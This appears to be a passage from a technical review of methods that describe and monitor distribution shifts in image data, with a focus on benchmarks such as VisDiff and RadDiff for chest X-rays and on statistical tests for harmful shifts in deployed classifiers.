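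Selecting examples before scoring helps with both difficulties. In the earlier example, the top-ranked 5% of deployment films had a concentration of 16%. If the team compares those 50 films with the top-ranked 50 reference films, the correct description has an AUROC of 0.58. The standard error also rises, to about 0.06, but only two or three of the 29 irrelevant candidates would now be likely to outrank the correct description. This assumes that the ranking doesn't also favour those candidates.

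Some important differences are far rarer than the white line. Only 42 of the 784,444 labelled vehicles in nuImages are ambulances, a concentration of about 0.00005. If a second collection had no ambulances, "ambulance" would have an AUROC of 0.50003, and three rounds of twenty random patches would include an ambulance about 0.3% of the time. Truetsch and colleagues point out that a self-driving car must still recognise ambulances. Searching by name would be better than waiting for a comparison to reveal something this specific and important.

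### Descriptions of a shift that isn't there

At a purity of 0, the sets don't differ, but the single-step VLM still named the original difference in 35% of cases. The benchmark's scoring rule counts these answers as correct, though in practice they would be false alarms. Truetsch and colleagues therefore consider accuracy at low concentration a better measure than accuracy at low purity, because a system can't raise it by reporting a difference that doesn't exist.

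The mistake is easy to make because the model is told to describe a difference and both kinds of image are still there. The hospital has both portable and standing films every month, whether or not the proportions have changed. "More portable films" would be a natural answer to any alarm, and anyone who had heard about the new ward would probably believe it.

VisDiff scored almost zero at a purity of 0. Dunlap and colleagues expected this because VisDiff discards candidates that fail a t-test at the 5% level. But the score shows only that VisDiff rarely named the original difference, and it might have returned some other false description. VisDiff tests up to thirty candidates without correcting for multiple tests, so at least one would often pass by chance.

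Neither benchmark includes ordinary pairs without a difference or gives credit for answering "no difference". This matters because shift alarms are sometimes false. If the hospital tests its films once a week at the 5% level, it will get two or three false alarms a year even if nothing changes. A pipeline that always produces a description will supply a plausible explanation for each one. The shuffling check described earlier would show the team how often this happens on its own data.

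### Singapore and Boston

A team using such a system in practice has no reference answer to check the descriptions against. Truetsch and colleagues had none either when they compared pedestrians in one district each of Singapore and Boston, as a company might before moving its self-driving cars from one city to the other. They found support for all eight top descriptions, which is encouraging because the differences were small and nobody had created them for the test.

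Five of the eight descriptions, including "people wearing work vests" and "people in construction zones", reflect the greater amount of building work in the Singapore images, so the list contains at most four separate differences. This repetition can be useful, because several related descriptions can make the cause easier to recognise. Here they suggest checking whether the car's software detects construction workers reliably.

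The evidence was also weaker than a benchmark answer. One piece of evidence was the average yearly temperature, 27.8 °C in Singapore and 11.0 °C in Boston. This makes it likely that T-shirts are more common in Singapore, but it doesn't show that they are more common in the images. People who already have a plausible description can usually find something that supports it. A stricter test would mix the eight descriptions with eight false ones and have someone judge them all without knowing which were which.

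The comparison also can't show what the system missed. For example, if the Singapore images contained a rare kind of mobility scooter, it probably would not have appeared on the list, judging by the low-concentration results. The building work may also have been specific to those streets in the weeks of recording, in which case "more construction workers" is true of the two datasets but describes the two cities poorly.

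### Noise, colour and other subtle changes

A new scanner or camera may change the noise, sharpness or colour of every image without changing what the images show. VisDiffBench doesn't include such differences, and AD-Diff Bench focuses on how road users and objects look. The closest evidence comes from two other benchmarks published in 2026, but both compare pairs of images rather than sets.

In *VDIFF-BENCH*, Wan, Zheng and Chang (2026) tested 11 models on 1,756 multiple-choice questions. Each question offers four statements about two images: the real difference, two false ones and "no difference". The researchers made many of the low-level changes by adding random noise to photographs of faces (with a standard deviation of 15 on the 0 to 255 brightness scale), shifting the colour of the whole image by at most 12 on the same scale, or smoothing the skin. The table shows accuracy for some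 of the models. Those at the bottom are small enough to run on a single computer.

| Model | Noise | Whole-image colour | Texture | Illumination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 86% | 88% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 84% | 83% | 76% |
| Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | 100% | 94% | 83% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 5% | 87% | 15% | 56% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (open-weight) | 45% | 22% | 9% | 55% |
| InternVL3.5-8B (open-weight) | 3% | 6% | 3% | 45% |
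| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The first category is officially called "noise/resolution", but all 150 of its image pairs have added noise. Loss of resolution has no separate score.

The best models noticed added noise every time, so VLMs can detect this kind of change. Judging a model by its overall ability can be misleading, though. Grok 4.3 answered 96% of questions about motion correctly but only 5% of those about noise. It also did well on colour, so even a good result on one low-level change doesn't reliably predict the result on another. The three smallest models chose "no difference" for 51% to 81% of the low-level questions, which is why many of their scores are below chance.

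This is a concern for teams that must keep their data on their own computers. Qwen3-VL-8B is related to the larger model that Truetsch and colleagues used as their proposer. That model may well do better, but a team should test it on a few dozen films with artificial noise or altered contrast before relying on it to describe a detector fault.

Every pair in this benchmark contains a real change, so a model that never chose "no difference" would gain an advantage, and its tendency to invent changes would go unnoticed. The capitalisation and punctuation of the options also gave some answers away. A method that used only these cues, without the images, scored 61% on questions about objects that appear or disappear, while GPT-5.4 scored 62%. In the four low-level categories, the method scored only 27% to 33%, so those results are more trustworthy.

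Kim and colleagues included human scores, which better show how hard such comparisons are. Their benchmark has about 13,000 questions in ten categories, and some of the image pairs are chest X-rays of the same patient on different dates. In the image-quality category, the task was to say which of two frames from a video looked better or worse. People had picked these as the best and worst of ten frames, based on blur, noise, overexposure and compression. Humans answered 99% of these questions correctly and the best model, OpenAI's o3, answered 88%, compared with 50% for guessing. Over all categories, humans scored 95.5% and the best model 77.8%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may have narrowed the gap.

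Models did much worse when they had to describe a difference in their own words than when they chose a description from a list. On 1,200 pairs with human-written descriptions, a language-model judge accepted at most 43% of any model's descriptions. The free-form task is closer than multiple choice to what a proposer does, because a proposer has no list that includes the right answer.

In another experiment, the researchers had GPT-5 describe the differences before answering the question. This slightly lowered its average accuracy, because it often wrote that there was no difference and then answered wrongly. A proposer that works from written descriptions could miss a subtle change in the same way.

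Accuracy depends heavily on the size of the change. When Kim and colleagues altered the brightness of one shape in a simple drawing, GPT-4o answered more than 70% of questions correctly only when the shift reached about 25%. At 5%, it did no better than guessing. Training on the benchmark's 1,300 validation questions raised a small open-weight model's score on image quality from 71% to 86%. A hospital could probably make similar gains by training a model on its own examples of detector faults.

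Comparing two sets of images may be easier or harder than comparing two single images. In most of the low-level tests, both images show the same face or scene, so almost everything else stays constant. The hospital's two sets show different patients, so a proposer has to separate a change in contrast from ordinary variation between bodies. But averaging over a set can reveal changes too small to see. Suppose films have an average brightness of 100, with a standard deviation of 20, and a new detector raises the average by 3. Nobody would notice this in two films, but with 1,000 films in each set, the increase is more than three standard errors.

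A short program can measure brightness, contrast, noise and sharpness on every film using almost no compute. The team can then add "brighter" or "noisier" to the candidates without depending on a VLM to detect the change.

### Comparing things that have no familiar name

The supposed advantage of a VLM over a program is that it can notice things nobody thought to measure. *Open-Weight MLLMs Cannot Compare What They Cannot Name* (Su and Kreshuk, October 2026) casts some doubt on this. Su and Kreshuk generated 20,000 drawings of ants whose body parts varied in size. They showed models two ants side by side and asked which had the larger legs, bristles, antennae or mandibles (jaws), or whether the sizes were about the same. The differences were large, and guessing would be right 33% of the time.

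The best open-weight models were correct about 90% of the time for legs and bristles. For mandibles, four of the five models scored between 33% and 39% in their standard mode, and the fifth scored 50%. When the researchers coloured the mandibles green and asked what they were, the models almost never answered correctly, and 99% of the wrong answers were "antennae". The models seem to have merged an unfamiliar part with a familiar one nearby. This would also explain why they compared antennae badly, with a best score of 57%, although they named highlighted antennae almost perfectly.

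Colouring the mandibles in both ants and calling them "green regions" raised Qwen3.8's score from 39% to 81%. The model could therefore compare the mandibles' lengths once they were marked. Su and Kreshuk note that this isn't a practical solution, because measuring a region that someone has already outlined doesn't require AI.

The study's title is stronger than its evidence. With extra reasoning before each answer, Qwen3.8 compared mandibles correctly 56% of the time, even though it failed to name them when they were highlighted. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra reached 80% on mandibles without highlighting. The researchers also tested naming only for antennae and mandibles, so the evidence for a link between naming and comparing covers only two body parts.

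Similar errors could hide a detector fault. A thin white line across a chest X-ray looks a little like a catheter, which is common on intensive care films and has a familiar name. If a proposer confuses the two, as the models confused mandibles with antennae, it will write "catheter". An embedding scorer might then confirm the description, since films with the line could match that word better than the other films do, and the team would look for a change in its patients instead of a broken machine.

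## Comparing sets of chest X-rays

RadDiff, which Shen and colleagues adapted from VisDiff for chest X-rays, is the most developed medical system. They measured its accuracy on pairs of X-ray sets with known differences, then used it to compare groups of patients. Nearly all of those differences concern disease or treatment. There is much less evidence on whether a system can describe differences caused by a new scanner or a different way of taking X-rays.

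### Reports in place of image labels

Shen and colleagues built their benchmark, RadDiffBench, from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays with radiologists' reports. They gave GPT-4o sample reports and asked it for differences that two sets of X-rays might show. Radiologists reviewed its 150 proposals and kept 57, which they rated as easy (23), medium (21) or hard (13). An easy example is enlarged versus normal-sized hearts, and a hard one is X-rays with and without a displaced rib fracture.

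No classifier could reliably detect arbitrary findings on an X-ray, so the researchers used the films' written reports to choose films for each set. A keyword search found reports with similar wording, and GPT-4o-mini assigned each one to the first set, the second set or neither, quoting the words that justified its choice. Radiologists checked this sorting and found it almost always correct. The average pair of sets has 614 films.

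Using radiologists' reports is a sensible shortcut, because a fracture is much easier to find in text than on an X-ray. But it restricts the benchmark to what radiologists write down. They usually mention a collapsed lung, but rarely that the contrast is slightly lower than last month. The prompt for GPT-4o also asked for variations in tissue density, abnormalities and anatomical structures, so differences in equipment were unlikely to come up.

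The sorting also leaves out films whose reports mention neither side of the comparison, so the pairs are cleaner than the hospital's two sets. In other pairs, the reports contain information that the films lack. Radiologists compare a film with earlier ones and write that something is "stable" or "worse". A single film can't show such changes directly, but one hard pair compares stable with worsening consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material), and another compares a worsening opacity behind the heart with no significant change.

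### Four additions to VisDiff

RadDiff adds medical models, joint use of images and text, repeated rounds and zooming. One round works like this:

1. CheXagent, a VLM trained on chest X-rays, writes a short report for each of twenty random films per set.
2. A language model, GPT-4.1-nano, receives these reports together with the films themselves, arranged in grids. It lists five to ten findings that are more common in one set.
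3. CheXzero, a CLIP-type model trained on X-rays and reports, scores each candidate on all the films.
4. The five or ten best candidates go into the next round's prompt with their scores, and GPT-4.1-nano tries to improve on them.
5. For the best candidates, it also gives the coordinates of a rectangle where the difference should be visible. The system cuts out these regions and builds new grids from them, so that small details take up more of the picture.

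Accuracy stopped improving after two or three rounds, probably because the candidates began to repeat. Shen and colleagues also warn that small errors in cropping or ranking can carry over from one round to the next. Because the scores from all the films influence the next candidates, a team that wants a valid significance test must exclude the held-out films from every round.

### From 1.75% to 47.37%

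Together, the additions raised the top-1 score from VisDiff's 1.75% to 47.37%. The table shows the scores as percentages, with half credit for partial matches. Each of the first five rows adds one change to the row above. The two refinement rows are alternatives, and the next row adds zooming to refinement.

| System | First answer | Best of five | Anywhere on the list | First answer, hard pairs |
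|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisDiff | 1.8 | 3.5 | 28.9 | 0 |
| Medical captions | 9.6 | 30.7 | 78.1 | 7.7 |
| Medical scorer | 28.9 | 57.9 | 78.1 | 7.7 |
| Radiology prompts | 29.8 | 62.3 | 84.2 | 7.7 |
| Films as well as captions | 33.3 | 63.2 | 86.8 | 0 |
| Refinement, five candidates fed back | 43.9 | 69.3 | 89.5 | 15.4 |
| Refinement, ten candidates fed back | 45.6 | 65.8 | 86.0 | 19.2 |
| Zooming (full RadDiff) | 47.4 | 67.5 | 90.4 | 23.1 |
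| Real reports, no refinement | 37.7 | 78.1 | 97.4 | 19.2 |
| Real reports, refinement | 50.9 | 78.9 | 91.2 | 42.3 |

On its own, the medical scorer CheXzero added 19.3 points, more than any other change. The score for the whole list stayed at 78.1%, so CheXzero helped by moving up good candidates that the medical captions had already put on the list. The general CLIP model seldom ranked those candidates first.

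Ranking is still the main weakness. The full system scores 90% when the best answer anywhere on its list counts, but only 47% when just the first answer counts. Replacing CheXagent's captions with real reports raised the first-answer score only to 51%, even though Shen and colleagues had used those same reports to sort the films, so the text was bound to contain the answer. They conclude from this small gain that CheXagent's captions are already good enough. That seems too generous for the hard pairs, where real reports raised the score from 23% to 42%.

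The smaller differences in the table are uncertain. With 57 pairs, one full match adds 1.75 points, which is exactly the difference between zooming and refinement with ten candidates. On the hard pairs, zooming had a lower best-of-five score (31%) than refinement with five candidates (54%). Shen and colleagues also used results on these same pairs to choose how many rounds to report, so the final scores may be slightly too high. GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, both proposed and graded the descriptions, and a stronger proposer might do better.

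The 23.08% score on hard pairs is the equivalent of three full matches out of 13. Excluding the two pairs that depend on earlier films would raise it to 27% at most. Some of the remaining pairs involve small details, such as lung nodules. *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (2026) points to a likely reason for the low score, since RadDiff's scorer also reduces each film to an embedding.

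These scores can hide errors in individual answers. One easy pair compares feeding tubes that had gone into the airway with feeding tubes in the stomach. The differences RadDiff proposed included more "endotracheal tubes located above the carina", the point where the windpipe divides. An endotracheal tube is a breathing tube and should normally end there, so RadDiff described a dangerous mistake as routine care. In another pair, the known difference was consolidation in the upper part of the right lung, but even after refinement, RadDiff described extensive opacities in both lungs.

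### Pneumonia deaths, COVID-19 and race

Shen and colleagues applied RadDiff to three comparisons that had no known answer. Radiologists reviewed the findings from all three and considered them meaningful and clinically consistent. This review checked whether the findings were plausible, which is a weaker test than a blind count of the findings on the films.

Shen and colleagues compared X-rays of pneumonia patients who died in hospital with X-rays of those who survived or died at least a year later, balancing the groups by age and sex. RadDiff described more tubes and catheters, more extensive opacities and more fluid around the lungs in the patients who died in hospital. An earlier study had also linked greater lung opacity to death from pneumonia. The tubes probably reflect how sick the patients already were, and the balancing did not account for intensive care.

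Such descriptions of treatment can still matter to a team that maintains a classifier. In *LADDER* (2024), several language models all identified chest tubes as common among X-rays that a pneumothorax (collapsed lung) classifier misclassified. Patients with a pneumothorax often have a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to rely on the tube.

Shen and colleagues compared COVID-19 patients over 60 with those aged 40 or younger, balanced by sex. They ran the comparison in both directions and report consistent results. RadDiff described overexpanded lungs and emphysema-like changes in the older group, and more acute, diffuse opacities in the younger group. However, the descriptions of both groups included fluid in the lungs (pulmonary oedema). The older patients may also have had emphysema before they caught COVID-19. Comparing older and younger patients without the disease would have shown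 how much of the difference was due to age.

The longer lists in the appendix contain clearer contradictions. One list compares pneumonia patients who died within 90 days with those who died in hospital. It includes both "absence of bilateral parenchymal opacities" and "widespread bilateral parenchymal opacities more frequent" for the same group. A team that used only the plausible entries could not tell which of these was true. Counting mentions of opacities in the patients' reports would be an easy way to find out.

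Shen and colleagues compared X-rays by race to try to explain how models can predict a patient's recorded race from an X-ray, which clinicians can't do. They trained a classifier on 15,000 X-rays, 5,000 each from White, Asian and Black patients, and it reached about 75% accuracy. They then gave RadDiff the X-rays of White and Asian patients that the classifier had labelled with more than 95% confidence. The X-rays of White patients more often showed features such as implanted catheters ending near the heart. Seven of the top ten descriptions for Asian patients emphasised normal findings, compared with none for White patients.

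Shen and colleagues conclude that the classifier relied on acquisition-related confounders, meaning differences in how staff took the films, and they connect the normal findings to underdiagnosis. Their descriptions don't establish either claim. Catheter position reflects treatment, and the examples they present don't mention exposure, projection or image processing. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* defines underdiagnosis as falsely claiming that a patient is healthy. Showing underdiagnosis would require comparing a model's diagnoses with correct ones, but this classifier predicted race. Differences in disease can't explain much of the classifier's ability, since *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* found that diagnostic labels predict race much less accurately than images do.

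Other papers offer better support for the acquisition explanation. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024), which Shen and colleagues cite, reports that adjusting for these parameters reduces underdiagnosis bias. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites earlier evidence that the view is a major contributor to race prediction. It also cautions that a model that can identify race doesn't necessarily use it for diagnosis. Shen and colleagues could test their explanation by matching the racial groups on view and exposure and measuring how much the classifier's accuracy falls.

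### Scanner, projection and processing

RadDiff's stated task is to find anatomical and pathological differences. Only one of its 57 pairs, which compares single-view films with PA and lateral films, is clearly about how the films were taken. Yet *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* lists changes in image acquisition hardware among those that can make a medical model less accurate over time.

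Embeddings of chest X-rays retain information about where the films came from. *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur, 2026) showed that source labels could be recovered from these embeddings. The labels came from how a dataset's files were organised, so the researchers do not claim to have identified hospitals. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 public image models. The models' agreement on which films were alike depended more on the source dataset and the view than on the findings. On average, two models shared only about 9% of a film's ten nearest neighbours, so changing the model could also change which films a team selects for description.

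Captions may remove this information before the proposer can use it. Zhang, Wu and colleagues did this deliberately with microscope images of tissue in *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation* (2026). They prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro to describe the biology but not the stain colour or brightness, then converted the descriptions into embeddings. In one experiment, all the normal tissue in the training set came from one hospital and all the tumour tissue from another, and the test set reversed this. Without colour correction, classifiers that used ordinary pathology embeddings had AUROCs near zero, because they had learned to recognise the hospital. The classifier that used the descriptions still had an almost perfect AUROC.

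That works very well for diagnosis but poorly for describing a new scanner. RadDiff's captions imitate radiology reports, so they probably lose much of the same information. The downsized X-rays in its grids could restore only some of it, so separate captions about image quality would still be useful.

It is less certain whether a VLM would get such captions right. *Can MLLMs Perceive and Describe Medical Image Quality Beyond Scores?* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models on faults in five kinds of medical images, though not X-rays. On questions about the type of fault, GPT-5.4 was right 68% of the time, compared with 77.5% for human experts and 28% for guessing. MedGemma, a medical model, was right only 48% of the time. Medical training helped RadDiff describe disease, but it may not help with equipment. Average accuracy over all question types was also lower for mild faults (56%)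 than for severe ones (67%).

Imaging the same thing on two machines isolates a scanner's effect more cleanly. Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSE*, had 8,141 matched images of prostate tissue from each of two scanning set-ups. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 3,840 features and a linear classifier to tell the set-ups apart. Because the tissue was the same, the features with the largest weights should reflect the scanning and not the patients. They illustrated these features with example images. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, used a language model to name features of medical images, and the same step might describe a scanner difference in words. Comparing hospitals with different scanners, like those in Guan and Zhou's pathology data, doesn't isolate the effect as well because their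 staining differs too. The X-ray team could avoid exposing patients twice by imaging a test object on both machines.

The hospital's records may already show a change of scanner, since medical images are usually stored in DICOM, a format with fields for the machine and its settings. *Meta-CLIP* (2026) uses several of these fields from MIMIC-CXR, including tube voltage, tube current, exposure and manufacturer. Researchers could use the same fields to build the pairs that RadDiffBench lacks, such as X-rays from two manufacturers. But the patients may also differ between manufacturers, for example if one company made all the portable machines.

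When the fields don't record a change, a program can measure the image and pass the result on as text. *Measurement-Aware Multimodal LLM for No-Reference Low-Dose CT Quality Assessment* (2026) does this to grade CT scans, giving its language model each image with six measurements and their percentiles among 1,000 training images. A caption for an X-ray could likewise include "more noise than 90% of reference films".

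One of its noise measurements replaces each pixel with the median of the surrounding 5 × 5 square, subtracts the result from the original image, and takes the standard deviation of the difference. If the hospital's white line is straight and two pixels wide, it covers at most 10 of the 25 pixels in a square, so the median removes it and it shows up clearly in the difference image. But the standard deviation hardly changes. If the line covers 0.1% of a film and is 50 brightness levels above its surroundings, it raises a noise level of 5 to only about $\sqrt{5^2+0.001\times50^2}\approx5.2$. The proposer should therefore receive the difference image as well as the standard deviation.

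A change of projection can also affect the models used to describe it. Portable films are usually anteroposterior (AP), with the beam passing from front to back. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) measured how much models' answers depended on the image. MedGemma-1.5-4B scored 46.8 on PA films and 30.9 on AP films, and Qwen3-VL-32B scored 26.2 and 16.3. The two groups of films had different mixes of findings, so the view may not explain the whole gap. But if a scorer makes more mistakes on portable films, the hospital's shift could create false differences in findings, as in the earlier breathing-tube example.

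Changes in how people write can similarly affect clinical text. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) used a fixed list of concept types to compare clinical notes with versions rewritten by language models. The rewritten notes were shorter and tended to omit medical devices. If the hospital began using a language model to tidy its radiology reports, a comparison based on those reports might show fewer breathing tubes even though the patients and X-rays had not changed.

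## Deciding whether a described shift is harmful

Even if "portable scan" correctly describes the hospital's shift, the team doesn't know whether the classifier now makes more mistakes. That depends on how often the classifier misreads portable scans and whether that error rate has changed.

### Two sources of extra error

Suppose the team divides the films into groups $g$, here portable and standing. Let $p(g)$ and $q(g)$ be a group's share of the reference and deployment sets, and $r_p(g)$ and $r_q(g)$ the classifier's error rates on that group. The overall error rates $R_p$ and $R_q$ then differ by

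$$R_q-R_p=\sum_g\big[q(g)-p(g)\big]\,r_p(g)+\sum_g q(g)\,\big[r_q(g)-r_p(g)\big].$$

The first sum is the effect of the changed shares, and the second is the effect of changed error rates within the groups.

If the classifier is wrong on 20% of portable films and 8% of standing films, its overall error on the reference set, where 10% of films are portable, is 0.10 × 20 + 0.90 × 8 = 9.2%. At the hospital, where 35% of films are portable, the overall error rises to 12.2% even if the classifier reads each kind of film as well as before. The larger share of portable films therefore adds 3 percentage points.

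The error rate on portable films may also have changed, because the new ward has its own patients and perhaps its own machine. The table shows three possibilities, with the error rate on standing films fixed at 8%.

| Error on portable films now | Effect of changed shares (points) | Effect of changed error within groups (points) | Overall error now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | +3.0 | −2.8 | 9.4% |
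| 20% | +3.0 | 0 | 12.2% |
| 30% | +3.0 | +3.5 | 15.7% |

"Portable scan" describes the shift equally well in all three cases, although the shift is almost harmless in the first and serious in the last.

The team can estimate the effect of the changed shares without new labels. The reference films have confirmed diagnoses, so the team only has to find the portable ones among them and count the errors. With 100 portable films in a reference set of 1,000, the estimate is 3 points, give or take 2. The team needs the description to do this, since a p-value alone doesn't identify groups to compare. Estimating the effect of changed error rates, however, requires correct diagnoses for deployment films.

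The split between the two effects also depends on the description. Suppose the team divides the films by age instead, and half the patients in each set are elderly, for both portable and standing films. The shares of the two age groups haven't changed, so the first sum is zero and all 3 points appear as a rise in error within both age groups. The team would conclude that the classifier had become worse at reading films from both age groups, even though it reads portable and standing films as well as before.

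### Labelling the named group

A description makes labelling more efficient by showing the team where to spend its labels. If a radiologist diagnoses 100 randomly chosen portable films from the deployment set and the classifier is wrong on 20, the standard error of that 20% is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.20\times0.80}{100}}=0.04,$$

or 4 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from about 12% to 28%. If the team had labelled 100 films chosen at random from the whole deployment set, only about 35 would have been portable, and the standard error would have been 6.8 points. The overall error would have had a standard error of 3.3 points, which is larger than the rise the team is looking for.

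Whether 100 labels are enough depends on the question. If the hospital has decided not to use the classifier on any group with an error rate above 10%, an interval of 12% to 28% is enough to decide, because all of it is above 10%. Showing that the error on portable films has risen is much harder, because the reference error rate also comes from only 100 films and has a standard error of 4 points. If the error rose from 20% to 30%, the measured difference would have a standard error of about 6 points. Labelling all 350 portable films in the deployment set would reduce this only to 4.7 points, because the reference set would still have just 100.

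The radiologist should make these diagnoses without seeing the classifier's output, which could influence them. The films should also be a random sample of the portable films, not the top-ranked ones.

Targeted labelling is the only practical option for a rare group. Only ten deployment films have the white line, and a random sample of 100 would include one of them on average. Even if the classifier misread all ten, giving ten patients a wrong result, the overall error would rise by less than a percentage point, and an operator who tracked only the average would probably miss the problem.

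### ImageNet errors and people

The best example of a description that led to a measured difference in accuracy comes from the VisDiff paper. Dunlap and colleagues compared photographs that two ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, both misclassified with ones they classified correctly, and found that the classifiers did worse on photographs with people. They checked this description with an object detector and measured accuracy gaps of 2.7 and 3.6 points.

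This is a good example for monitoring because the researchers tested the description's implication on a much larger set of images. But they started from known errors, which required labels. A team that has only a shift alarm can't split its deployment films by whether the classifier was right. It can split its reference films that way and describe the classifier's mistakes there, which is close to what Domino does. If "portable" appears in the descriptions of both the mistakes and the shift, the team has a good reason to label portable films first.

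The measured gap also limits how much harm such a shift could do. With a gap of 2.7 points, raising the share of photographs with people by 25 percentage points would add about 0.7 points to ResNet-50's error. Classifiers trained on ImageNet lose 11 to 14 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, and VisDiff found that some ImageNetV2 classes have more pictures of people. If the same gap holds there, going from no people to people in every photograph would explain at most 3.6 of those points, so most of the loss must have another cause even if the increase in people is real.

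### Two hospitals with large shifts

A large shift can also leave accuracy unharmed. Guan and Zhou tested PathGen-CLIP, a vision-language model for pathology, on detecting tumours in small images of tissue from five hospitals. Three hospitals with the same type of scanner supplied the reference set of 33,560 images. The other two used different scanners, one made by Hamamatsu and one by Philips, and the researchers drew 20 batches of 5,000 images from each.

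They divided each measure of shift by its usual value for batches drawn from the reference set. One measure, the Mahalanobis distance, accounts for how much each feature normally varies. They measured performance by the model's AUROC for telling tumour images from normal ones.

| | Hamamatsu scanner | Philips scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Shift by MMD, relative to normal variation | about 25 times | about 25 times |
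| Shift by Mahalanobis distance, relative to normal variation | about 130 times | about 270 times |
| Change in AUROC | −0.23 to −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.06 |
| Change in confidence | −0.05 to −0.06 | +0.09 to +0.12 |

Any reasonable shift test would have detected a shift at both hospitals. "Tissue images from a different scanner" would also have been a correct description at both, but the model performed much worse at one and slightly better at the other. The hospital where it improved had the larger shift by Mahalanobis distance.

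The last row is a measure that Guan and Zhou propose for detecting harm without labels. If $p_i$ is the predicted probability of a tumour in image $i$, the model's confidence on $n$ images is

$$\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|p_i-0.5\right|.$$

A prediction of 0.80 contributes 0.6 to this average, while one of 0.53 contributes only 0.06. In every batch, average confidence and performance moved in the same direction. However, batches from one hospital share its scanner and staining, so the comparison in effect has only two data points. Every batch also contained equal numbers of tumour and normal images, whereas in ordinary use average confidence could change just because tumours became rarer.

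### Tests aimed at harmful shifts

Several researchers have designed tests that should raise an alarm only when a shift makes a model worse. The test with the weakest assumptions uses labels. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) argues that a monitor should ignore benign shifts, and gives an example in which the share of one class falls from 70% to 30%. The classes form two well-separated clusters, and a boundary halfway between them misclassifies only about 2% of each class, so the overall error stays at about 2% for any mix of the two classes.

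Their test follows the average error since deployment began. After $t$ labelled examples, it computes a lower confidence bound $L_t$ on this average and compares it with an upper bound $U_0$ on the reference error. It raises an alarm when

$$L_t>U_0+\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the increase that the team is willing to tolerate. The lower bound is valid at all times at once, so the team can check after every film and still keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen limit. Running an ordinary test every week doesn't give this guarantee. The labels can arrive late, and the type of shift doesn't matter. The loss must be bounded, but it need not be the plain error rate. A hospital could count a missed pneumonia as five times worse than a false positive.

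The drawback is low sensitivity to small changes. With 1,000 labelled reference films, the simplest bound (Hoeffding's inequality) adds 4.3 points to the measured error of 9.2% at 97.5% confidence. If the hospital tolerates an increase of 1 point, $L_t$ has to exceed 14.5% to set off the alarm, so an actual error of 12.2% would almost never do so, however many deployment films the hospital labelled. Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend tighter bounds, which might lower the limit to 12% or 13%. Averaging from the first day also slows the response. If the ward opened after 1,000 films, the average error after another 1,000 would be only 10.7%.

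Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce the delay by adding unlabelled data. A second model supplies provisional labels, and a few true labels correct its average error, as in prediction-powered inference. In one experiment, the monitor received one labelled image and fifteen unlabelled ones at each time step, while the researchers gradually added noise to the images. The true error passed the limit at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760 and the labels-only method at about step 800, while a method without labels raised none in the period studied. In a second experiment, on questions put to a language model, the error passed the limit at step 280. The new method raised an alarm at about step 500 and the labels-only method at about step 530. These gains of 30 to 40 labels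 are useful but modest. The default settings also allowed a false-alarm probability of up to 25%, which may be too high for a hospital.

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, replace the labels with a second model's estimates of the first model's error on each input. They use labelled reference data to choose a threshold above which an estimate marks the input as a likely large error, and the monitor tracks how often estimates exceed it. The method can work with quite poor estimates because it only has to separate large errors from small ones. On four tabular datasets, the estimators explained less than 30% of the variation in error. After a shift, they still flagged 40% to 90% of the large errors, and usually less than 25% of the flagged inputs were false alarms, although in some cases 40% were.

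The guarantee against false alarms assumes that inputs flagged by mistake don't become more common in deployment. Amoukou and colleagues don't claim that this always holds exactly, but they argue that a substantial increase would require a shift that specifically targets those inputs. In the hospital example, the assumption can fail more easily. Suppose the estimator flags 20 of the 1,000 reference films, all portable, and four of those flags are wrong. If portable films become 3.5 times as common and nothing else changes, 14 flags per 1,000 films will be wrong. These extra errors matter little if the correct flags increase in the same proportion, since the classifier really is making more mistakes. But if the new ward has a better machine whose films the classifier reads well, the estimator may keep flagging them because they look portable, and so raise a false alarm.

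*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) uses disagreement between classifiers. Its method, Detectron, trains new versions of the deployed classifier to contradict the original on the deployment data while still performing well on the training data. If the training data determine how a deployment film should be read, the new versions can't contradict the original without getting worse on the training data, so easy disagreement means the original's answers on those films are partly arbitrary. Detectron compares the amount of disagreement with the amount the same procedure produces on unused reference data. To keep performance on the training data the priority, the loss gives each of $n$ deployment examples a weight of only $1/(n+1)$, so contradicting all of them counts for less than one extra correct answer on the training data.

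Detectron needs very few examples. On the tissue images that Guan and Zhou used, it detected the shift in 97% of trials with ten images, compared with 42% for the best competing method. On a remake of a standard photograph collection, it detected the shift in 37% of trials with ten images and 83% with fifty. These results show that Detectron is sensitive, but not that it can ignore harmless shifts, because the null hypothesis was that nothing had shifted and all three shifts the researchers tested reduced accuracy. Data like those from the hospital with the Philips scanner would better test whether it can ignore harmless shifts, because the ideal result there would be no alarm.

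| Method | Deployment labels | Main assumption | Meaning of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
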